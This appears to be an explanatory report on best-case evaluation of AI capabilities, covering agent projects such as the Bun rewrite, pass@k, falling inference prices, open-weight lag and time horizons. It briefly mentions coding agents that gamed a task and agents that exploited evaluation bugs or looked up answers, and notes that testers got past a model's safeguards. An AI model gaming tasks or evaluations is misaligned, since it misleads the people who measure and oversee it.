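# Early-warning evaluation of AI capabilities: what best-case tests reveal before a capability becomes common

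## What does it mean to test AI under favourable conditions, and why do it?

Early-warning evaluation tests what an AI system can do under favourable conditions, so that people learn of a new capability before it becomes common. These conditions may include a large budget, many attempts, expert set-up, human help or a model that few people can use. A test that provides them is called a best-case evaluation. Most of the systems that researchers now test this way are agents, which are language models that take a series of actions with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to reach a goal. An agent works inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

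A project in May 2026 had nearly all of these advantages at once. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, had agents translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the same job would take a small team of engineers a full year. He works for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours with the model on a translation guide, then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. He ran about fifty automated workflows, in which at least two instances of Claude looked for faults in the code that another had written. He spent most of the 11 days reading the output and repairing the workflows. Bun also had a test suite with a million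 assertions, which are automatic checks that the program still behaves as it should. Willison (2026) gives the estimated bill as $165,000 at the prices that outside developers pay, and points out that Anthropic's staff do not pay it.

Ordinary users get less from such tools, though how much less is uncertain. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti and colleagues in which generative AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Only experienced programmers gained, although the less experienced used AI for a larger share of their code (37% against 27%). Those figures predate most of today's coding agents. Anthropic later studied real sessions with its own agent, Claude Code, and found that people in every major occupation succeed at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers do. The study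 counted a session as a success if the person got what they set out to get, so it offers little evidence of how large a job they could have attempted.

### Best case, average and dependability

A capability here means something that a system can do under at least one set of conditions that people can actually arrange. The Bun rewrite is good evidence of such a capability but weak evidence of the same agents' average performance on large programs. Average performance is the share of attempts that succeed over many tasks run in the same way. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic or standard scoring that researchers use to compare models, usually report this average. Best-case performance is the most that a system achieves when evaluators give it ample resources and help it past failures unrelated to the ability being tested. Elicitation is the work of drawing this performance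 out of a model through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training.

Dependability, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls reliability, is a separate property. The paper divides it into parts taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A dependable agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, copes with small changes in wording or surroundings, can tell when it is likely to fail, and does limited damage when it fails. A very capable system can lack these qualities even when a modest one has all of them within its range. Lead time is the time between the first credible evidence of a capability and its widespread use.

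A small example shows why an average cannot stand in for a best case. Suppose that two agents each succeed in half of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same fifty tasks and never solves the others. Agent B solves every task half of the time. Their average scores are identical, and Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that a mean success rate cannot separate an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random. Now give each agent ten attempts per task and keep the best. The relevant quantity is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

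pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With ten attempts at each task, Agent A still solves fifty tasks, while Agent B solves each task with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. A firm that wants to hand over one of A's fifty tasks should prefer A, but B's results are more informative about what may soon be possible. The calculation assumes somebody can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for code with a good test suite and much harder for legal advice.

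### Seven advantages and how each could end

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, April 2026) surveys experiments that give a fair idea of what favourable conditions look like in practice. Each of these conditions would become ordinary in a different way.

The most obvious favourable condition is a large budget. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. Money will remain a barrier until the same work becomes cheaper or the result is worth the price to many buyers. Some of the expense may also be waste. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an app on Apple's App Store, the whole run cost about $1,000, but developing and submitting the app cost $25.

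Repeated attempts are harder for outsiders to detect, because whoever presents a success need not report the failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, raise this problem with AI-written papers that pass peer review. A developer can cheaply generate and submit many papers, then announce only the one that was accepted. The advantage of making repeated attempts ends when a single attempt becomes more likely to succeed, or when users can easily tell good results from bad ones.

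An expert scaffold incorporates what its builder learned through trial and error. Two minutes into Sumner's first full run, his agents began to disrupt one another's work with commands that affected their shared files, and he had to rewrite their instructions. An ordinary user would need a product that already incorporates such lessons, or a model that doesn't need them.

Human help is meant for incidental obstacles, such as a crashed server or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from software. The line between an incidental obstacle and a missing ability is not always clear. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and gamed the task when left alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. That guidance may have supplied part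 of the ability itself, and it will remain a special condition until agents can guide themselves. A CAPTCHA differs because websites put it there to keep software out. It stops being an obstacle when agents learn to pass it or site owners let them in.

The capabilities of an unreleased or restricted model, such as the one Sumner had, become common when its developer opens it to the public or a competitor sells an equally capable one. They may also spread through an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In that case, no company can withdraw access later.

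Evaluators who study dangerous abilities may switch off a model's safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that stop it from helping with harmful requests. The public can also use these abilities without safeguards once people find ways around them, or once an equally capable open-weight model lets people remove the safeguards themselves. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) reports that American and British government testers examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and got past the built-in safeguards they tested in most cases.

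The last advantage is a tidy environment, with a clear goal, the necessary files and a quick signal of success or failure. Bun's test suite provided this kind of environment. So did the human-built tests behind vinext, a reimplementation of the web framework Next.js that a Cloudflare engineer produced with Claude for about $1,100. Follow-up analyses concluded that the method would transfer poorly to software without such support. Agents may learn to work in messier environments. Organisations may also tidy their own work by writing the tests and instructions that agents need, but that could be slow and expensive.

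### The argument in four premises

Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors argued for best-case evaluation in April, writing that capabilities possible today only under favourable conditions "might soon be widespread" and that people need to anticipate them before then. The May 2026 version, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), explains that early notice lets companies prepare to profit from a new capability, while governments work on its dangers and other organisations become better able to withstand it.

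"Might" is a cautious word, and a mere possibility would not justify much preparation. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The special conditions behind a demonstration tend to fall away, so that the capability reaches people who never had them.
2. This takes a usable amount of time.
3. Tests can detect the capability before the conditions fall away.
4. Someone who learns of the result can act on it.

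Different evidence bears on each. Prices, releases of open-weight models and measurements of dependability show whether a capability still depends on favourable conditions. Dependability matters because few people will build a routine around something that works one time in twenty. Adoption figures help show how long a capability takes to become common, and Kapoor and colleagues rely on the observation that diffusion, the spread of a technology into routine use, lags behind gains in capability. Comparing what evaluators found in a model with what others later got out of it helps show how well evaluations detect capabilities. The record of what companies and governments did after past warnings is evidence of whether warnings lead to action. Kapoor and colleagues added a small piece to that record when they told Apple about their App Store result four weeks before publishing it, in case spammers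 adopted the method.

The premise that a capability will stop needing favourable conditions is in tension with the premise that people will have time to prepare. If the conditions stop mattering within weeks, the capability will spread before anyone can prepare, and if that takes decades, there is little reason to hurry. The argument is strongest when the change takes months or a few years, and there is no reason to expect every capability to change at the same pace.

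Misuse is a partial exception, because harm does not require widespread use. A hostile government can supply its own money, experts and patience, so best-case tests of dangerous abilities may already show what the most worrying users could do. Similarly, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions.

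Their paper is also an early statement of the whole idea. They wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone acquire weapons, and to look for early signs in weaker models before training a stronger one. They argued that evaluators should bring out latent abilities by prompting or further training, since the language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its results. They also noted that a published result can alert attackers to what is possible and even show them how to elicit it. The warnings from such tests were chiefly meant to inform decisions about training and releasing particular models. Kapoor and colleagues write for a wider audience, cover useful abilities as well as dangerous ones, and consider how abilities that some agent has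 already shown will spread.

### What benchmark scores miss

Benchmarks are a convenient source of early warnings because they are repeatable and allow fair comparison between models, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that the scores can overstate or understate what a model can do.

A benchmark score can overstate ability, partly because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to train models on tasks that increasingly resemble those in benchmarks. At least one leading evaluation platform, Harbor, is also a training platform. Test questions leak into training data, and agents have looked up answers online and exploited bugs in evaluations. SWE-bench asks agents to fix faults in real software projects, but the projects' maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass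 the automatic tests. Benchmarks also leave out much of the vagueness and disorder of real work.

The opposite error arises when an agent that could do a task fails for an incidental reason, such as meeting a CAPTCHA, reaching a limit on how often it may call a service, or getting stuck on a faulty button. With hundreds of tasks, nobody can step in each time. Repeating Carlini's compiler project a hundred times would also cost $2 million, so benchmark designers settle for shorter tasks and smaller budgets, which make it hard to find an ability that appears only with ample resources. Evaluators can't simply correct a score for these errors, because their sizes vary from task to task and one may hide the other.

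Benchmarks also stop registering further advances once several models score near the top. Pillay recounts that GLUE, a 2018 test of language understanding, lasted about a year before researchers considered it solved. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, available models scored 2% in November 2024, and OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2% a month later. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

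Benchmarks are still needed, and Kapoor and colleagues present best-case tests as a complement to them. A test run only once or twice cannot rank models, because luck may affect the results more than the difference between the models does. One success also doesn't show how often the agent would succeed again. They therefore recommend that evaluators measure the success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, wherever they can afford to, and publish it alongside the best result.

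Failure in a best-case test is stronger evidence that a capability is missing than a low benchmark score, because favourable conditions remove many of the incidental explanations. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model, additional computing power and the open web, and they did all of the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' manuscripts, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. Lack of money was probably not the cause, since both runs ended with less than half of the credits spent and the agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. A poor scaffold was a more plausible cause, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments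 with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the scaffold its developer makes for it. They saw nearly all of the same failures. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the manuscripts and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the group plans to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models.

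## How soon does a costly or restricted capability become cheap and available?

Of the favourable conditions a capability may depend on, money and restricted access are the two whose end is easiest to date, because providers post their prices and developers announce their releases. Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text no longer than a short word. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. That is a nearly twentyfold fall each year. But GPT-3.5 was already an ordinary product in 2022, and it is less clear that a $20,000 agent run, or a model that only a few organisations may use, will become common in the same way.

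### Why a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for each answer. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, divide the network into parts and use only some of them for each token. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model learns to imitate the large one's answers on many tasks with far less computation.

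Chips also improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the performance per dollar of graphics processors used for machine learning doubles about every two years. Competition lowers prices too, because a company can charge well above its costs only while no rival offers the same capability. In mid-2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS.

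Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the effects of algorithms, hardware and competition on falling prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so they assumed that its price stays close to the cost of the processors that run it. The price decline for open-weight models should then reflect better hardware and algorithms, while any faster decline in the wider market should reflect shrinking profit margins. For hardware, they used an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. Their figures imply that this is the product of factors of about 3.2 for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware and 1.2 for competition. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the price fell by a factor of 11.7 a year.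 The factor for algorithms was almost the same, at 3.3, but the factor for competition was 2.5.

The algorithmic factor includes distillation and better training data, because the method cannot separate their effects from those of better algorithms. This factor is the most likely to continue. A company can give up its profit margin only once, so a forecast that extends the AIME figure for many years includes a saving that will run out.

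Hardware may now contribute more than it did in those data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Extra capacity doesn't guarantee lower prices, though, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to the same page.

### How fast prices have fallen

Published estimates of the yearly decline run from less than twofold to 900-fold. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds fixed.

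Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that could match the scores of earlier leading models on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across all the scores tracked, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 per year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would persist.

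A price per token leaves out how many tokens the model uses. Reasoning models, which write long intermediate workings before they answer, can charge less per token and still cost more per question. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark. They took the cheapest provider's prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted the equation

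log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t,

where t is time in years and the logit is a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price for a fixed score, and the yearly factor of decline is e^(−β₂). Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, because a buyer who cares about cost would choose among those.

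The price of a given level of performance fell each year by a factor of 5.3 on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), 11.7 on AIME (5.3 to 25.9) and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified (0.7 to 32), which tests software repair. The summary figure of 5 to 10 times a year is based on these results. The software result is the most relevant to agents but also the weakest, because it rests on 13 data points and its interval is consistent with no decline at all. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell faster for stronger performance, by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores compared with 1.7 in the lowest.

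Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a newer estimate, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, in September 2026. They also counted the tokens that models used, and took the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the price of reaching a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, a factor of about 13 a year. For example, an OpenAI model scored 81% on GPQA Diamond in the first half of 2025 at an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

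The cost of reaching a given score fell fastest when the score was new, by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it and 32% a quarter two years later. These rates are equivalent to about a 75-fold and a 5-fold fall per year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can charge a premium until competitors arrive, but they did not test this. They also warn that developers may train models specifically for these benchmarks, and that real users do not keep switching to the cheapest model.

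*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline across the whole market. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks, and measured how the price of a token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7 a year. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall between January and July 2026.

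Zhu's estimate depends heavily on how one measures capability. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs consistent with leaked test questions. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the estimated decline under every method Zhu tried, because the index depends on both the order of the models and the distances between them. The index also gives a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. In a subset of 56 models with usage data for 2025, the decline was about 7-fold a year unweighted and more than 20-fold weighted by use. That subset covers only one marketplace and one year, but it suggests that the market-wide figure understates the decline for the models people actually used.

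Differences between buyers may explain part of the remaining gap. The estimates of 5 to 13 times a year are the better guide for someone who can look for the cheapest model that will do a particular task. A company that stays with one supplier may see a decline closer to Zhu's. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability, its price per token still fell by just 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. Different periods and benchmarks may account for that, but nobody has yet reconciled the two sets of results.

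Zhu's work also does not settle what happened to the price of a completed task. The November 2026 revision of the paper withdraws the first version's result on this because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to all earlier months. The corrected estimates are too uncertain to show whether the price rose or fell. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they do not contradict the estimate of 13 times a year.

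### From a yearly factor to a waiting time

If a task costs C₀ today and its cost falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it costs C₁ is

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(r).

For an agent run that costs $20,000, about what Carlini's C compiler cost, to fall to $200, the cost must drop by a factor of 100. The numerator is therefore ln(100), or about 4.6, and the time required depends only on r.

| Yearly factor | Basis | Time from $20,000 to $200 |
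|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | Zhu, price per token across the market | 9 years |
| 5 | Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 2.9 years |
| 10 | Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 2 years |
| 13 | Emberson and Roodman, as Pplware reports | 1.8 years |
| 50 | within the token-price range of Epoch AI | 14 months |

For rates between 5 and 50, the wait is one to three years, which would give most institutions enough time to act. The wait depends as much on the target price as on the rate. A business that would pay $2,000 waits half as long as a hobbyist with $200, and a business that would otherwise hire a team of engineers for a year may not need to wait at all.

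A constant r is also a simplification. Suppose the decline starts at 66% a quarter, slows evenly to 32% over two years and then stays there. This is one reading of Emberson and Roodman's averages. The first hundredfold fall would take about 16 months, and the second would take nearly three more years. Extending the early rate would therefore predict reasonably well when the first businesses could afford a capability, but the date it gave for everyone else would be much too early.

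The greatest uncertainty is whether these rates apply to long agent runs. The studies mostly test models on short questions with known answers, for which developers can build small, specialised models. A week of work on a compiler involves long contexts, repeated testing and recovery from errors, and a small model that matches a large one on science questions may not match it on such work. Some of the cost may also come from things other than tokens, such as rented servers or an expert's time, whose prices follow their own trends. For a task like this, the formula is best used with several values of r, including a low one.

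### Why the newest capabilities can become more expensive

While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model rose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this cost grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year across their three benchmarks, as models became larger and reasoned for longer. In one early case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both trends can happen at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best available result costs ten times more.

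If the starting cost C₀ of each new capability grows by a factor of g a year, and costs then fall by a factor of r a year, a capability that appears one year later takes an extra ln(g)/ln(r) years to reach the same target price. With g at 3 and r at 10, the extra wait is nearly six months. With g at 18 and r at 5, it is 1.8 years, and people on a fixed budget would fall steadily further behind the best demonstrations. The philosopher Toby Ord has expressed a similar worry about the growing use of computation when models run. Developers can spread the one-time cost of training over all users, but each use of a reasoning model adds a new cost. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts much of this analysis but argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

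Several results suggest that AI progress depends less on higher spending than the cost of record-setting runs implies. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, they found that record scores on GPQA Diamond had advanced 48% faster than the cost-adjusted ones, but the difference was only 14% on AIME and 12% on SWE-bench Verified. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model can complete with a given probability. When Redwood counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of what a human would have cost, the horizon grew about as fast as it did without the limit. However, models complete few of the longest tasks, and those are probably the cheaper ones, so this doesn't show that long tasks in general are becoming affordable.

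Lower production costs may also take time to reach customers. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes, in discussing Emberson and Roodman's report, that capabilities can become cheaper to deliver without user prices falling. If only one company has a capability, it can keep the price high or refuse to sell. Both price and access then depend on when someone else can match the capability.

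### How followers catch up while leaders move ahead

In Pilz, Heim and Brown's simple model of this process, compute efficiency is how much AI performance a developer can get from a given training budget. It improves when hardware gets cheaper or algorithms get better. When it does, more developers can afford to train a model to a given level (the access effect), and every developer, including the richest, can train a better one (the performance effect).

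Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training a model, a follower can spend $100 million, and training efficiency triples each year. The follower can match the leader's original model after ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years. By then, spending $1 billion again gives the leader the equivalent of ten times as much training as its original model had, so it is as far ahead as it was at the start. A new capability would therefore tend to appear first with the biggest spenders and reach others after a delay. This supports early-warning evaluation, because testers with access to a handful of leading developers can see much of what is coming.

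The delay could lengthen if the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's. Training costs for leading models have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited by Hindustan Times. If the follower's budget in the example stayed at $100 million while the leader's grew at that rate, the leader would outspend it 35 to 1 after a year, and the wait for that year's model would be 3.2 years. But followers can raise money too, and they can read published methods, learn from a competitor's product what is achievable, and train on its outputs. Users need no training budget once a developer sells access or releases the weights. Measured delays are much shorter than the example suggests.

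### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators measure the delay by finding the earliest closed model that performed about as well as a given open-weight model. An Epoch AI report from 2024, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, put the best open models about a year behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for dangerous abilities, later used outside data to put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

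AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly to closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The tests included separate cyber tasks and simulated networks. The Decoder adds that the open models cost much less to run than the older closed systems they matched, and that AISI saw the shorter gap as leaving defenders less time to prepare.

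These figures are good evidence that exclusive access to a cyber capability now lasts months rather than years. The earlier and later figures come from different tests, so AISI's own cyber series is better evidence that the gap has narrowed. That series covers two models in one field, where training material and automatic feedback are plentiful, and the gap may be different in other fields. Price also affects the comparison. On GPQA Diamond in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered most of the best value at low and moderate cost, while closed models had the lowest error rates. Someone who needs the best performance may still have to wait even when less demanding users do not.

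A lag between release dates also differs from lead time. A developer may use a model internally, or give it to outside evaluators, months before release. If the first credible evidence of a capability comes from this early use, people have longer to prepare than the lag suggests. The lag also ends when someone publishes the weights, even though few people own the hardware to run the largest models. Others can rent hardware or pay a company that hosts the model, but both options cost money and leave the provider some control over use.

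Epoch AI estimates that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the best closed models by a year or less. A person with such a card needs no supplier's permission to run these models and pays little beyond electricity, and nobody can monitor the use. Of the available measurements, this delay comes closest to showing when access no longer limits who can use a capability.

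However, the comparison uses benchmark scores, which may overstate a small model's ability for the reasons that apply to cheap models generally. A single card also limits how much text the model can keep in memory and how quickly it can write. A long agent run needs a lot of memory and speed, and an attack or a software project may need many agents working at once. A year is therefore a more plausible estimate for answering hard questions at home than for repeating an eleven-day programming project there.

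### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, largely for defensive security work. AISI had found that the model was a step up from earlier systems on its cyber tests, and Mythos was the first to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-stage network attacks. The case is a rare chance to see how long one company's restriction keeps a capability scarce.

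Another closed model was the first to match Mythos, and it did so quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to a single family of models. By 4 June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) had named a cyber version of GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos as the level that open models might soon reach. OpenAI seems to have needed about two months at most to match Mythos. It can hardly have copied Mythos in that time, so more likely both companies were already close to the same ability. When developers are that close, one developer's decision to restrict its model is a poor guide to how long the capability will stay rare.

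Open-weight models took longer. In June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, told Figueiredo that they might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. AISI's July comparison suggests that the two open models it tested had not caught up with Mythos. Both were out by July, at least four months after the closed models they matched, so those closed models came out no later than March 2026. If the same lag applied to Mythos, an open-weight model would have reached its level between August and November 2026.

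That range is a projection and could be wrong in either direction. AISI measured the lag over a period of steadier progress, so the lag after an unusually large advance may be longer. It may also be shorter, because the gap had been narrowing and a second company's success shows that the advance did not depend on a secret only Anthropic had. Completing a simulation is also a coarse standard, since two models can both finish the same exercise while one does so far more often. A rival may therefore match the result well before it is equally useful to an attacker or a defender.

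## When does something an AI managed once become something it does dependably?

Few people will rely on a capability that usually fails, even if everyone can afford it and has access to it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in ten attempts, or pass@10, is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Researchers write the probability that all k attempts succeed as pass^k, which equals p^k if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. To have a 90% chance of ten successes in a row, an agent needs a success rate of about 99% per attempt.

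Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. METR, a research non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, runs each agent several times on the same software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of these sets of runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. A standard model with independent runs predicted about 60%. Repeating a task therefore brings fewer new successes than the formula for pass@k implies. But an agent that has solved a task once is more likely to solve it again than its average score suggests.

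### Attempts that something can check

An AI that succeeds only occasionally can still produce a dependable result if it makes many attempts and something can pick out a correct one. A test suite can often do this for a program, and a proof checker, software that verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof, can do it for mathematics. The user sees only the accepted answer, so the failed attempts matter only for the time and computing power they use.

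*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported an early demonstration with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model now long outdated. The model solved 15.9% of the software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, while the best system limited to one attempt solved 43%. If every task had had a 15.9% chance of success, 250 independent attempts would have solved practically all of them. The remaining 44% were either beyond the model or so hard for it that 250 attempts were too few.

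The result also depends on the quality of the checker. Suppose that it accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The probability that the accepted answer is correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If an agent succeeds 20% of the time and a checker lets through 1% of its wrong answers, 96% of the answers that pass are correct. If the checker lets through 20% of wrong answers, only 56% of those that pass are correct, and further attempts do not raise that share. Rarer successes need stricter checkers. If the agent succeeds only 2% of the time, a checker that lets through 1% of wrong answers brings the share of correct answers to just 67%.

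Software tests are less strict than the maintainers who decide what enters a project's code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes (pull requests, or PRs) to three projects, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR expressed the models' approval rates as a share of this baseline. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The share of tasks that the models solved to the maintainers' satisfaction was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

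Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the bug. METR does not think the rejections show a fundamental limit on ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. But anyone who used these tests to choose among hundreds of attempts would have picked many changes that a maintainer would reject.

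Many tasks have no such test. Checking whether a legal opinion or a business plan is sound may take an expert nearly as long as writing it would have. If an AI produces ten drafts and only one is good, the expert may have to review all ten to find it. An AI can become dependable at such work only if its success rate on each attempt rises.

### Turning rare successes into frequent ones

Developers can raise that rate through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), asked whether this adds new abilities or makes existing ones more frequent. They compared models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more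 problems when given many attempts. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find occasionally, and that their solutions lost some variety.

Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the original model couldn't solve however many times it tried. Both results may be right, because the training methods differed. Success over many attempts is also hard to interpret in mathematics, because a model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning or a lucky guess.

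If Yue and colleagues are right about most training, an answer that a model finds once in several hundred attempts is a good candidate for something its successor will do routinely. If long training also adds abilities, those rare successes remain a useful warning, but their absence is less reassuring. In either case, developers need a way to recognise a good answer before they can reward it. Tasks without a checker are likely to lag because users can't select the best attempt and developers have a weaker signal to train on.

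### How far does the 80% time horizon trail the 50% horizon?

METR's time horizons can be used to estimate this lag in months. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agents' success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two had similar doubling times of 204 and 207 days.

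Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the gap. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of skilled human work. If λ is this constant failure rate, the probability of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is therefore T_p = −ln(p)/λ. Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon removes λ:

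T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32.

If a long task were a chain of steps that must all go right, and the agent could not recover from its mistakes, doubling the length of the task would square the probability of success. The agent's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, would be 1/69 as long as its 50% horizon, and its 99.9% horizon would be 1/693 as long.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-failure-rate formula badly. The forum discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces METR's announcement, which also gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the older set of tasks. The formula predicts 93 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, rather than the predicted 3.1 times, because Opus 4.5 did unusually well on long tasks without a matching improvement on short ones. Its 80% horizon was slightly below the 32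 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model.

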